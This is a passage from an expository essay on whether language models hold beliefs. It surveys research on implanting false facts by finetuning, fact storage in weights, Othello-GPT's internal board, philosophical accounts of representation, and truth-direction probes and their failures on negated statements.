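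To test whether the finetuned models were only pretending, the researchers told a model without that finetuning to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but badly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Finetuned models mostly stuck to the false fact under the same scrutiny, so finetuning produced something more stable than this kind of pretence.

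To measure internal similarity, they trained a probe on activations for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. After either finetuning or prompting, the probe classified most of the false claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false, except in the most egregious cases. The probe did little to distinguish beliefs that collapsed under questioning from beliefs that survived it.

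The researchers therefore tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics they had left alone. They then trained adversarial probes, which look for any direction that separates false from true, on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes picked out most of the false facts, but failed on all the finetuned facts about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. The researchers included true implanted facts so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a fact was implanted. Even so, one probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so a probe that can tell an implanted fact from a genuine one may not be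 detecting disbelief.

The egregious facts stayed brittle even after finetuning. A model trained to accept inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As in Geraldine's case, the attitude differed between settings. The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well finetuning would work, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most tests. Egregious facts also needed more varied training documents. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once, belief in one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50% on open questions.

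The likely explanation is that other things the model has learned count against these facts. Orbits, tides and the paths of spacecraft all depend on the law of gravity, and the finetuning probably leaves most of what the model learned about them in place, whereas hardly anything depends on whether Dustin Johnson turned down an offer. If this is right, how easily a model can gain one belief on its own depends on how much else is connected to it. The same is true of people, who could come to believe the story about the golfer in a minute but would have to give up a lot of physics to believe the one about gravity.

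When the finetuning left out the web pages and a special tag at the start of each invented document, models brought up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. But the change to the weights could be very simple. Ten passes through the documents still implanted the facts well when the researchers restricted the change to rank one in each matrix they trained, as in a ROME edit.

### Twenty facts in a row

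If each fact had its own place in the weights, learning a new one wouldn't disturb the others. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when *cooled* below −10°C.

When training repeated the same statement of each fact, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. In a further experiment, accuracy on an earlier fact depended on how the model learned the later ones. It was 8–9% after ten later facts taught by repetition and 44–48% after ten taught with varied examples, regardless of how the model had learned the earlier fact. Repetition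 also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the difference.

The researchers also tried to keep each change closer to right angles with the previous ones. In the two-weight unit, changes at right angles would not have interfered with each other. The adjustment cut the overlap between changes, already below 1%, by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts did not clearly improve (47%, against 44% without the adjustment).

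In 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements, a model answered none of the questions about an earlier fact correctly. Yet the probability it gave to a sentence stating the fact had typically kept 69% (on a logarithmic scale) of the increase from the original training. Over two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. Much of the forgetting seems to have been a failure to retrieve the fact, as with the mice whose fear returned when researchers activated the labelled cells. O'Neill and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because they tracked only one sentence per fact and didn't show that the lost answers could be recovered.

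### Taking the weights apart

Other researchers have looked for separate parts in the weights without starting from a particular fact. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided up feed-forward matrices in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, by how sharply the loss rises, on average over many texts, when the weights move in a given direction. Directions that matter for nearly every text get a higher average than directions that matter for only a few.

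They then removed the low-scoring directions from three layers. The model had recited the memorised passages they tested almost perfectly, but after the change it could recite only 3% of them. It kept 95–106% of its earlier performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the relevant facts in the prompt, but only 74–86% on questions that it had to answer from memory. Its performance on arithmetic fell even further. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

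Recalling facts therefore seems to depend more than reasoning does on narrow parts of the weights, though the effect varied with the kind of fact. Accuracy hardly changed for common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% for rare kinds, such as who runs a company. An obscure fact may be stored more separately than a familiar one that the model uses in many contexts. But Merullo and colleagues removed all the narrow directions together, so they didn't show that any single direction corresponded to a single fact. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) has a similar limit. Setting a small group of weights to zero stopped models of up to 2.8 billion weights from reciting memorised passages and left their performance on other text intact, but it removed the passages as a group.

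A more ambitious approach, parameter decomposition, tries to split all of a network's matrices into parts that it uses separately. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, require the parts to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to be such that the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input. That work was mainly on toy networks. A year later, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved method to a real, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

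$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Each component responds to one direction, *v*, in its input and produces output along one direction, *u*. Splitting the weights 2 and 1 into a share for each key was a decomposition of this kind.

Because one matrix can be divided up in many ways, the method adds a strict condition. A second network predicts which components the model needs for a given token, and switching off any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should then leave the output unchanged. If it were enough to switch off all the unneeded components at once, one could satisfy the condition by inventing a separate component for every training text, which would reproduce the model's answers without showing how the model computes them.

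The method found about 10,000 components in use across the model, with an average of 205, or 2.1%, needed for each token. It didn't use more components when given a larger supply, which suggests that the divisions aren't simply an artefact of the settings. Many components had recognisable functions. For example, some responded to unclosed brackets, and others to the start of an emoticon. When the researchers changed the output of one emoticon component, the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

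The division is far from perfect. The model with only the components marked as needed predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A long enough search can also find combinations of supposedly unneeded components that ruin the output when switched off. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they picked the emoticon example because it looked easy. Conventional training on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

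It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion weights. They then asked another model to spot the odd one out among texts that activated a component, and it was right 20% and 22% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Their own method, which ties each component to a feature in the activations, scored 62% and 57%. The only model they have applied their method to in every layer is the much smaller GPT-2 small. One component they found there responds to the names of American television networks such as NBC and Fox, and feeds into another that is active in news contexts generally.

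That is closer to a stored fact than a bracket is, since a model that goes from "NBC" to "news" has something like the information that NBC broadcasts news. Removing components selected for a particular feature in Qwen-3-8B also affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones. But on the paper's measure, the targeted feature changed only about a twentieth as much as other features, so this is far from deleting one item and leaving the rest unchanged.

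### Is this the hidden code?

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden discrete code, like a word processor's, would seriously undermine their case. They argued that Network A's facts couldn't be separately active because the network used all its weights every time. That reason doesn't hold for the four-layer language model. Every weight still enters the arithmetic, but for any one token the model can do without most of the components and still produce reasonable text. So we can ask the Clouseau question, about which belief was active, of the weights as well as the activations.

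None of the components these methods have found has the content of a whole proposition, such as "Austin is the capital of Texas". The fact might consist of several components that together take the model from Texas and "capital" to Austin, some of which also help it produce Sacramento for California. The fact would still count as stored separately if someone could change that group so that the model could no longer give Austin but could still give Sacramento. None of these studies found such a group from the weights and then removed it. ROME can change one answer while leaving most related answers intact, but it seems to do so by blocking the old fact, which doesn't require knowing how the model stored it.

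Ramsey and colleagues also wanted critics to show that a discrete code was likely, not just possible. A code with a separate entry for every fact now looks unlikely, because what happens to a new fact depends heavily on what the model has already learned, and later facts interfere with earlier ones. Facts seem likely to be stored discretely to varying degrees, with obscure facts easier to add or lose alone than well-connected ones. Common sense may not require more than this. Henry could forget only where he had left his keys, but he could hardly forget that refrigerators are cold without losing other beliefs too.

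## What makes an activation pattern a representation?

An activation pattern that is too brief to be a belief may still represent something. A spoken sentence has a meaning although it is soon over, and a glimpse of a passing car can be wrong about the car's colour. "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) considers activation patterns only as candidates for belief, so it does not clearly separate the question of whether a pattern is a belief from the question of whether it represents anything.

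Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a state a representation, most of them devised with people and animals in mind. A small network trained on a board game is a good test case for all these accounts, because we know exactly what there is for it to represent.

### A network that has never seen a board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Four discs start in the middle, white on D4 and E5 and black on D5 and E4. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens with F5, for example, the white disc on E5 turns black, and White can reply with D6, F4 or F6.

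Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a board. As Goldstein and Levinstein recount, it learned to give legal moves a high probability. Every game starts with one of four moves, and a version trained on games with only three of these openings did just as well on games with the fourth, so it hadn't simply memorised games. But it might have picked up shallow patterns in the lists without keeping track of the discs on the board.

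To find out, the team trained 64 probes, one per square, to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), non-linear probes, which are small networks themselves, had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when the network's weights were still random. Linear probes did much worse. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives their accuracy as 76–79%, only slightly above the 73.8% that non-linear probes achieved on the untrained network.

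The team then changed the activations so that the probes read a different board, and the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. For example, after Black plays F5, turning E5 back to white would make F6 illegal for White and make C5, E3 and G5 legal. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

A non-linear probe can do some computing of its own, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probe might have worked out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed this worry by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes could then read the board, and editing the activations along linear directions changed the predicted moves.

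A little arithmetic explains why the labels mattered so much. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour *c*, with +1 for black, is then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives their product, though a non-linear probe can compute it. The network had the information about colour, but in a form that a linear probe for colour couldn't use. That form suits the task because one rule for legal moves in terms of "mine" and "yours" works for both players.

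Later work has mostly supported this picture. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* tested seven kinds of language model, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and also found evidence that they learn the board. In a new test of the original network, *How High Is 0.6?* found that linear probes were 98.6% accurate for "mine" and "yours" but only 74.5% accurate for colour. Remembering who placed each disc and ignoring every flip would give a higher accuracy than 74.5%, so that result isn't evidence that the network encodes colour linearly. A researcher who had used linear probes with only the colour labels would have wrongly concluded that the network hadn't learned the board.

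### Information and causes

On informational accounts, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition, on which a state carries the information that E5 is mine only if, under suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain that E5 is mine. Other philosophers require only that it become more probable. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses mutual information, which measures how much the activations *h* reduce uncertainty about a property *Z*:

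$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the disc on E5 is equally likely to be mine or yours, the uncertainty is one bit. A probe that gets the answer right 98% of the time leaves at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.86 bits of information about whose disc it is.

But many things carry information about something without representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a network that just copied the list into its activations would carry all the information about the board. The success of linear probes is more informative, because it shows that the information is in a form that later layers could easily read.

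Dretske's strict definition also leaves no room for error. If a state carries the information that E5 is mine, then E5 is mine. Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about during a learning period, so it misrepresents if it later occurs when that thing is absent. Training is the obvious learning period for a network, although its states are seldom perfectly reliable even then. *Use and usability* (2026) describes another way to allow for error, which is to count only information in a specified usable format. If the information must be linearly readable, even the best linear decoder will make some mistakes, and we could call those misrepresentations. But the network itself might never make those mistakes.

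On causal accounts, what a state represents depends on what causes it. Cells in a frog's visual system fire when a fly passes, but they also fire at a small pellet. If a state represents whatever causes it, these cells represent "fly or pellet" and never misrepresent anything. Fodor answered that one causal link can depend on another. A mule painted with stripes can make you think of a zebra, but only because zebras do, and zebras would still make you think of zebras even if painted mules didn't. So the thought is about zebras, and the mule has caused an error. Suppose an odd sequence of moves produces the "E5 is mine" pattern when the disc there is the opponent's. On Fodor's account, this is an error if the sequence produces the pattern only because positions where E5 really is mine produce it too.

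Fodor also required representations to have effects. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probing result to finding that someone who calls out legal moves in your game has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid to match your board. If they never looked at the seeds, the grid would carry information but have no effect on their calls. The edits to Othello-GPT rule out this possibility for the network, because editing even one layer has some effect on its output. Editing several layers works better. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the activations work like scratch paper, where many layers write the board while many are also using it.

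### Maps and functions

A subway map shows how to get around partly because the connections between stations on paper mirror those underground. Structural accounts apply this idea to inner states. There must be a mapping φ from the parts of the representing system to the parts of what it represents, such that a relation *R* among the first corresponds to a relation *S* among the second:

$$R(a,b) \;\Rightarrow\; S(\varphi(a),\varphi(b))$$

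Such correspondences are too common to be enough for representation. Morgan (2013) points out in *Representations gone mental* that a map of the New York subway may also match the connections among some of the neurons in your brain, but it doesn't represent those connections. The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel therefore also requires that causal relations keep an animal's internal map in line with its target, and that the animal use the map to guide its behavior. These conditions also allow for error, because without them a map that failed to match New York could count as a perfect map of something else.

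Editing Othello-GPT's internal states provides evidence that they form a map of the board, which reading the state of each of the 64 squares separately can't provide. For example, D4, E5 and F6 lie on a diagonal, so changing the disc on E5 should affect whether White can play on F6. The network's predictions after an edit generally follow the rules for the edited board, so the effect of its state for one square must depend on its states for others, in much the way that the lines on the board require.

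Teleosemantic accounts, which Ruth Millikan developed, explain content by function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts. Similarly, a state represents what it was selected to track, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing. People can still disagree about what a state was selected to track. Toads have cells that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these cells were useful because such objects were often flies. If the cells represent flies, they misrepresent when they respond to a pellet, but if they represent small, dark, moving objects, as Karen Neander holds, their response is accurate even though the pellet isn't food.

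For networks, training plays the role of natural selection. Unlike mutations, its adjustments aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this doesn't matter, because both processes keep what works. Training selects weights, and a pattern gets its function from the weights that produce it, so even a pattern that lasts a fraction of a second can have a function. The weights that produce the "E5 is mine" pattern survived training because they helped the network predict legal moves, which they could do only if the pattern usually occurred when E5 was mine. If the pattern occurs when E5 is yours, it has failed to do what training selected it to do.

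### Does a firing pin represent the trigger?

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey argued that philosophers had focused so much on explaining what representations are about that they had neglected what makes something a representation. Ramsey's "job description challenge" is to explain how a physical state functions as a representation. Morgan illustrates the challenge with a kidney. Once a physiologist has explained how the kidney's structures and hormones filter blood, calling some of them representations would explain nothing more.

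Ramsey thinks many supposed representations in neural networks are like the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the gun. It carries information about the trigger, has the right effect and was designed to do so, but we can explain the shot without saying that the pin represents the trigger. The supposed representations likewise respond reliably to some feature and pass the effect on, so Ramsey thinks they are better described as "relay circuits". He doesn't count weights as representations either, because he sees them as only disposing a network to behave in certain ways. If such networks were the right account of people, we would have no inner representations and therefore no beliefs. The 1990 paper reached the same conclusion, but Ramsey's later argument would apply even if activation patterns lasted for years.

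Ramsey readily accepts one kind of representation, the kind that belongs to an inner model. Engineers use a scale model to learn about a real aeroplane, and a mind might similarly work things out by operating on parts that stand for parts of the world. By this test, a single state that responds to E5 looks like a relay, but the network's internal board as a whole is much more plausibly a representation. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Linear probes can also read which discs the latest move flipped. To explain why the network predicts F6, we have to mention what its internal board has at D4 and E5, and that those squares are in line with F6.

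Millière and Buckner report later studies which suggest that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than one compact procedure. They also know of no evidence that it plans ahead by simulating future moves on its internal model of the board. But a narrow rule such as "F6 is legal if D4 is mine, E5 is yours and F6 is empty" takes the state of the board as its input, so relying on thousands of such rules would not show that the network lacks a representation of the board.

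Morgan argues that Ramsey's relays and models are the same thing when properly defined, and that even plants have inner structures that qualify as models. If so, passing Ramsey's test doesn't make a state mental. *Representation Re-construed* defends the scientists Ramsey criticises, proposing that they describe states as representations only in systems they see as organisms, with goals and behaviour, which excludes guns. On that proposal, whether Othello-GPT represents anything depends partly on whether we are willing to see it as having a goal, which probing can't determine.

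### Harding's tests for a language model

Without choosing between these accounts, Harding turns the three criteria that most philosophers share (information, use and the possibility of error) into tests that researchers can run on a model.

A successful probe is enough to show that activations contain information. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher removes it, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model should prefer "is" to "are". If removing information about grammatical number changes their probabilities from 99% and 1% to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. A switch from "is" to "was" wouldn't be evidence of this, because both verbs are singular.

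The third test works in the opposite direction, by correcting a suspected error. Suppose a model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, it had misrepresented the word. The same test would work on Othello-GPT. Suppose the network wrongly predicts F6 for White when E5 is already white, and the probe classifies E5 as "yours" instead of "mine". If correcting E5 makes F6 less likely, the network had misrepresented the board. If the probe had classified E5 correctly from the start, the network would have represented the board correctly but used that representation badly.

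In practice, researchers cannot remove exactly one piece of information from a network's activations, because the same ones carry information about many properties and researchers can check only some of these. Harding therefore treats the tests as ideals that experiments approach to different degrees. A single vector carries information only in relation to the vectors the network would produce for other inputs, much as a raised flag is a signal only if it could have stayed down. So a representation can be momentary even though its content depends on lasting facts about the network.

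*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops the third criterion. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, even though the map is accurate. Success or failure therefore depends on how a system uses its representations as well as on whether they are correct. Yetman requires instead that the information enable behaviour that holds up when conditions change slightly. The map example does show that a wrong output isn't always due to a wrong representation. But this is a reason to run Harding's third test, which can distinguish errors in a representation from errors in its use. A state that could never be wrong about anything would also be hard to distinguish from Ramsey's relays.

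### From Othello to language

In their 2026 paper, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main condition of each account. Probes show that activations carry information about the world, including where places are and when events happened. Edits and tracing show that this information affects the output. For structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was given grids of 0s containing a single 1 and had to name the direction of the 1. After examples using only some directions, such as north and east, it could also name the others, and it could still do the task when the researchers rotated the whole scheme of directions. For function, Goldstein and Levinstein point to training. They acknowledge failures, such as incoherent inner maps of a city in models trained on routes through it. They also allow that representation comes in degrees,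 and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions a little.

Much of this evidence comes from different states in different models. It shows that networks can meet each condition, but to show that a particular pattern is a representation, researchers would have to find that it meets all the conditions of at least one account.

Millière and Buckner raise a deeper problem, though not in reply to Goldstein and Levinstein. Even evidence from both probing and editing a state doesn't show that the state can be *incorrect*, because that depends on what it is supposed to track. Training can give a state a function, but in a language model it is unclear which one. Othello-GPT learned from lists in which every move was legal, so the way to predict the text well was to track the board accurately. People's writing is less reliable. For example, many people have written that bulls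 hate the colour red, although bulls are provoked by the movement of the cape. A state that leads a model to say "red" is working as it should if its function is to predict what people write, but it is wrong if its function is to track facts about bulls.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict text, as it surely is for a physics textbook. This answer works where the text is mostly true, but it doesn't settle the example of the bulls. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the later stages of training make the difference, because they reward answers for being factually accurate. This reply seems more promising, though human raters can reward only what they *think* is accurate. It also implies that the same activation pattern could be a mistake in a finished chatbot but not in the model it was trained from.

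### Representing a claim without believing it

A pattern that represents something, and can be wrong about it, may still be nothing like a belief. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, features for the rhyming word become active before the model writes the line leading up to that word. Those features represent a word, but if the line ends differently, the model has dropped a plan rather than made a false claim. A plan succeeds if the world comes to match it, whereas a belief has to match the world as it already is. The "E5 is mine" pattern is like a belief in this respect, because it is wrong if the disc is yours.

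A belief must also guide what its owner does by serving as the owner's view of how things are. This adds little for Othello-GPT, which has a single task and treats whatever board it represents as the current one. But a language model has to represent the claim that kangaroos are reptiles even to deny it, and it may repeat the claim in a story while rejecting it in a biology lesson. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this makes the use of a belief harder to test than the use of grammatical number. If a model represents a subject as plural, we know which verb form to expect. We can't similarly predict what a model will write if it believes that kangaroos are marsupials, because that also depends on what it has been asked to do and on everything else it takes to be true.

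## Do the patterns that track truth work as beliefs?

To have beliefs, a language model must be able to distinguish what it takes to be true from what it merely represents, such as the events in a story. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal tag, a feature of the activations that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. Truth directions are the best-studied candidates for such a tag.

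### Finding a truth direction

Suppose a model's activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and it produced these for four statements:

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1.2, 2) | 10.4 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (0.8, 2) | 9.6 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−0.9, −2) | −9.8 |
| Tokyo is in France | (−1.1, −2) | −10.2 |

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones. Here that gives (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). To score a statement, we multiply its first number by 2 and its second by 4, then add the results, as in the last column. True statements get positive scores and false ones negative. If "Madrid is in Spain" produces (0.9, 1.8), it scores 9, so the direction also works for a statement we didn't use to find it.

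This doesn't yet show what the two numbers stand for. Either could track something that merely correlates with truth in these examples.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like pattern: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each of them more or less fully.

A pattern is accurate if what we read from it is mostly right on matters where we'd expect the model to have true beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and mostly false ones wouldn't. Davidson's interpreter similarly starts by assuming that a stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes "humans have free will" and most of economics. On settled questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a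 probe that detected one of those instead of truth would be just as accurate.

Coherence means that the readings fit together. If the pattern marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the denial of either as false. The readings should also fit together for combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If rewording a sentence changed the reading, we couldn't say which reading was the model's view. Coherence isn't enough either, because a description of an imaginary world can be coherent but mostly false.

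A pattern is uniform if we can read it the same way on every topic. A direction that pointed to truth for cities and to falsehood for numbers would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that their reason for requiring uniformity is largely practical. A uniform pattern would let researchers read the model's view on questions whose answers they don't know. A model that tracked truth differently on different topics might still have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation of truth. Uniformity alone is also not enough, since a direction for sentence length could work the same way on every topic.

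The last standard, use, requires the model to use the pattern as a belief when it generates text. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, explains why with an analogy. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong. You could forecast well by reversing them, but your forecasts wouldn't be his beliefs, because he trades on the tips as they are. A probe might likewise extract accurate answers that the model never uses. To test for use, a researcher might push the activation for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity and see whether the model now recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. But features for the tone or language of an answer also affect what a model writes, so affecting the output isn't enough to make a pattern a belief.

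None of the four standards requires a pattern to last. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but leave open whether to require it, partly because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how beliefs held at one time should fit together. So even a pattern that met all four standards would be a candidate for a momentary judgment rather than a standing belief. Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) use "belief" for the brief state. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, they define beliefs as representations that emerge in response to a given input.

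A model that fails the standards could still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation of truth. Decision theorists, for instance, infer people's beliefs from their preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models because a model's behaviour provides little evidence of what it believes, and because its activations are easy to inspect. The first reason has weakened now that models also work as agents.

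### The word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, which were small networks with several layers, on Meta's model OPT 6.7b. They used about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had learned something more general than facts about one subject, and the accuracy was impressive.

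Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model, and tested them on scientific statements and their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right about 81–83% of the ordinary statements, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the ordinary statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

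The two-number model shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose the first number tracks truth and the second tracks whether the two place names usually go together. For statements without "not", the two numbers always have the same sign. But "Paris is not in Japan" is true although the names don't go together, so its activation is (1, −2). The direction (2, 4) gives it a score of 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe classifies it as false. "Paris is not in France" is false, but its activation is (−1, 2), which scores 6, so the probe classifies it as true.

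More generally, let *g* be the size of the first number and *s* the size of the second, and let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A direction found from statements without "not" gives a negated statement the score

$$2\tau\,(g^2 - s^2)$$

So the probe is right about negated statements if the truth signal is stronger than the other signal, and systematically wrong if it is weaker. If we use both affirmative and negated statements to find the direction, the second number averages out to zero. The resulting direction, (2, 0), works for both kinds of statement.

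Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth without using labels at all. Their method, from 2022, takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives these the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises indecision, so giving both sentences a probability of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss. The formula doesn't use the right answer. The hope was that the probe would find truth, because negating a sentence switches its truth value.

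Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often above 80%, but only 62% on the one decoder-only model they tested. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, the probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference, but the adjustment failed for these sentences. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, so its outputs were coherent in the required way but did not track truth.

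### Directions that survive negation

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on simple, unambiguous statements. In the version with 13 billion weights, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was roughly opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion version, a single direction worked for both.

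Marks and Tegmark also checked whether a truth direction might just separate likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about cities, the probability the model gave a statement correlated negatively with its truth (−0.63). A direction that separates true from false statements both with and without "not" therefore can't simply be tracking likely text. They also changed activations along the directions they had found, which caused models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the models use those directions.

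In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave an explanation of the earlier failures similar to the two-number model. They found one direction that separates true from false with or without "not", and another along which true and false swap sides when the sentence is negated. According to a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, the same two-dimensional structure appeared in several models, and a classifier based on it sorted simple statements into true and false with 94% accuracy.

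Whether a truth direction still works on negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes did no better than chance on any topic in Llama-2-7B, but they beat chance on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A further test showed that the pattern came from the trained model and not from the probes. The probes were perfect on the trained Llama-3.1-8B but did little better than guessing on a version with random weights.

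How well a probe works on negated statements also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that every false statement ranks above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more than the other. In the two-number model, *s* starts out larger than *g* and ends up smaller. Bürger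 and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so their two-dimensional picture may describe one stage in the model's processing.

The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found is therefore real but limited. A capable model has, at a suitable layer, a direction that separates simple true sentences from simple false ones, whether or not they contain "not".

### All four standards at once

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, using linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probe directions reliably changed what the models did, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Coherence was moderate, and training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across topics. The results were particularly encouraging for individual heads.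 Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. (Functionalists define a mental state by what brings it about and what it does.)

This is the most direct evidence so far that something in a language model works like a belief. Its strength depends on three of the standards. The first is uniformity. A probe trained on many topics can do well on all of them even if the model has no common tag for truth. Suppose a model marked truths about cities with one number and truths about sums with another, and each number stayed at zero for other topics. A probe that added the two numbers would work on both topics, though the model might never add them.

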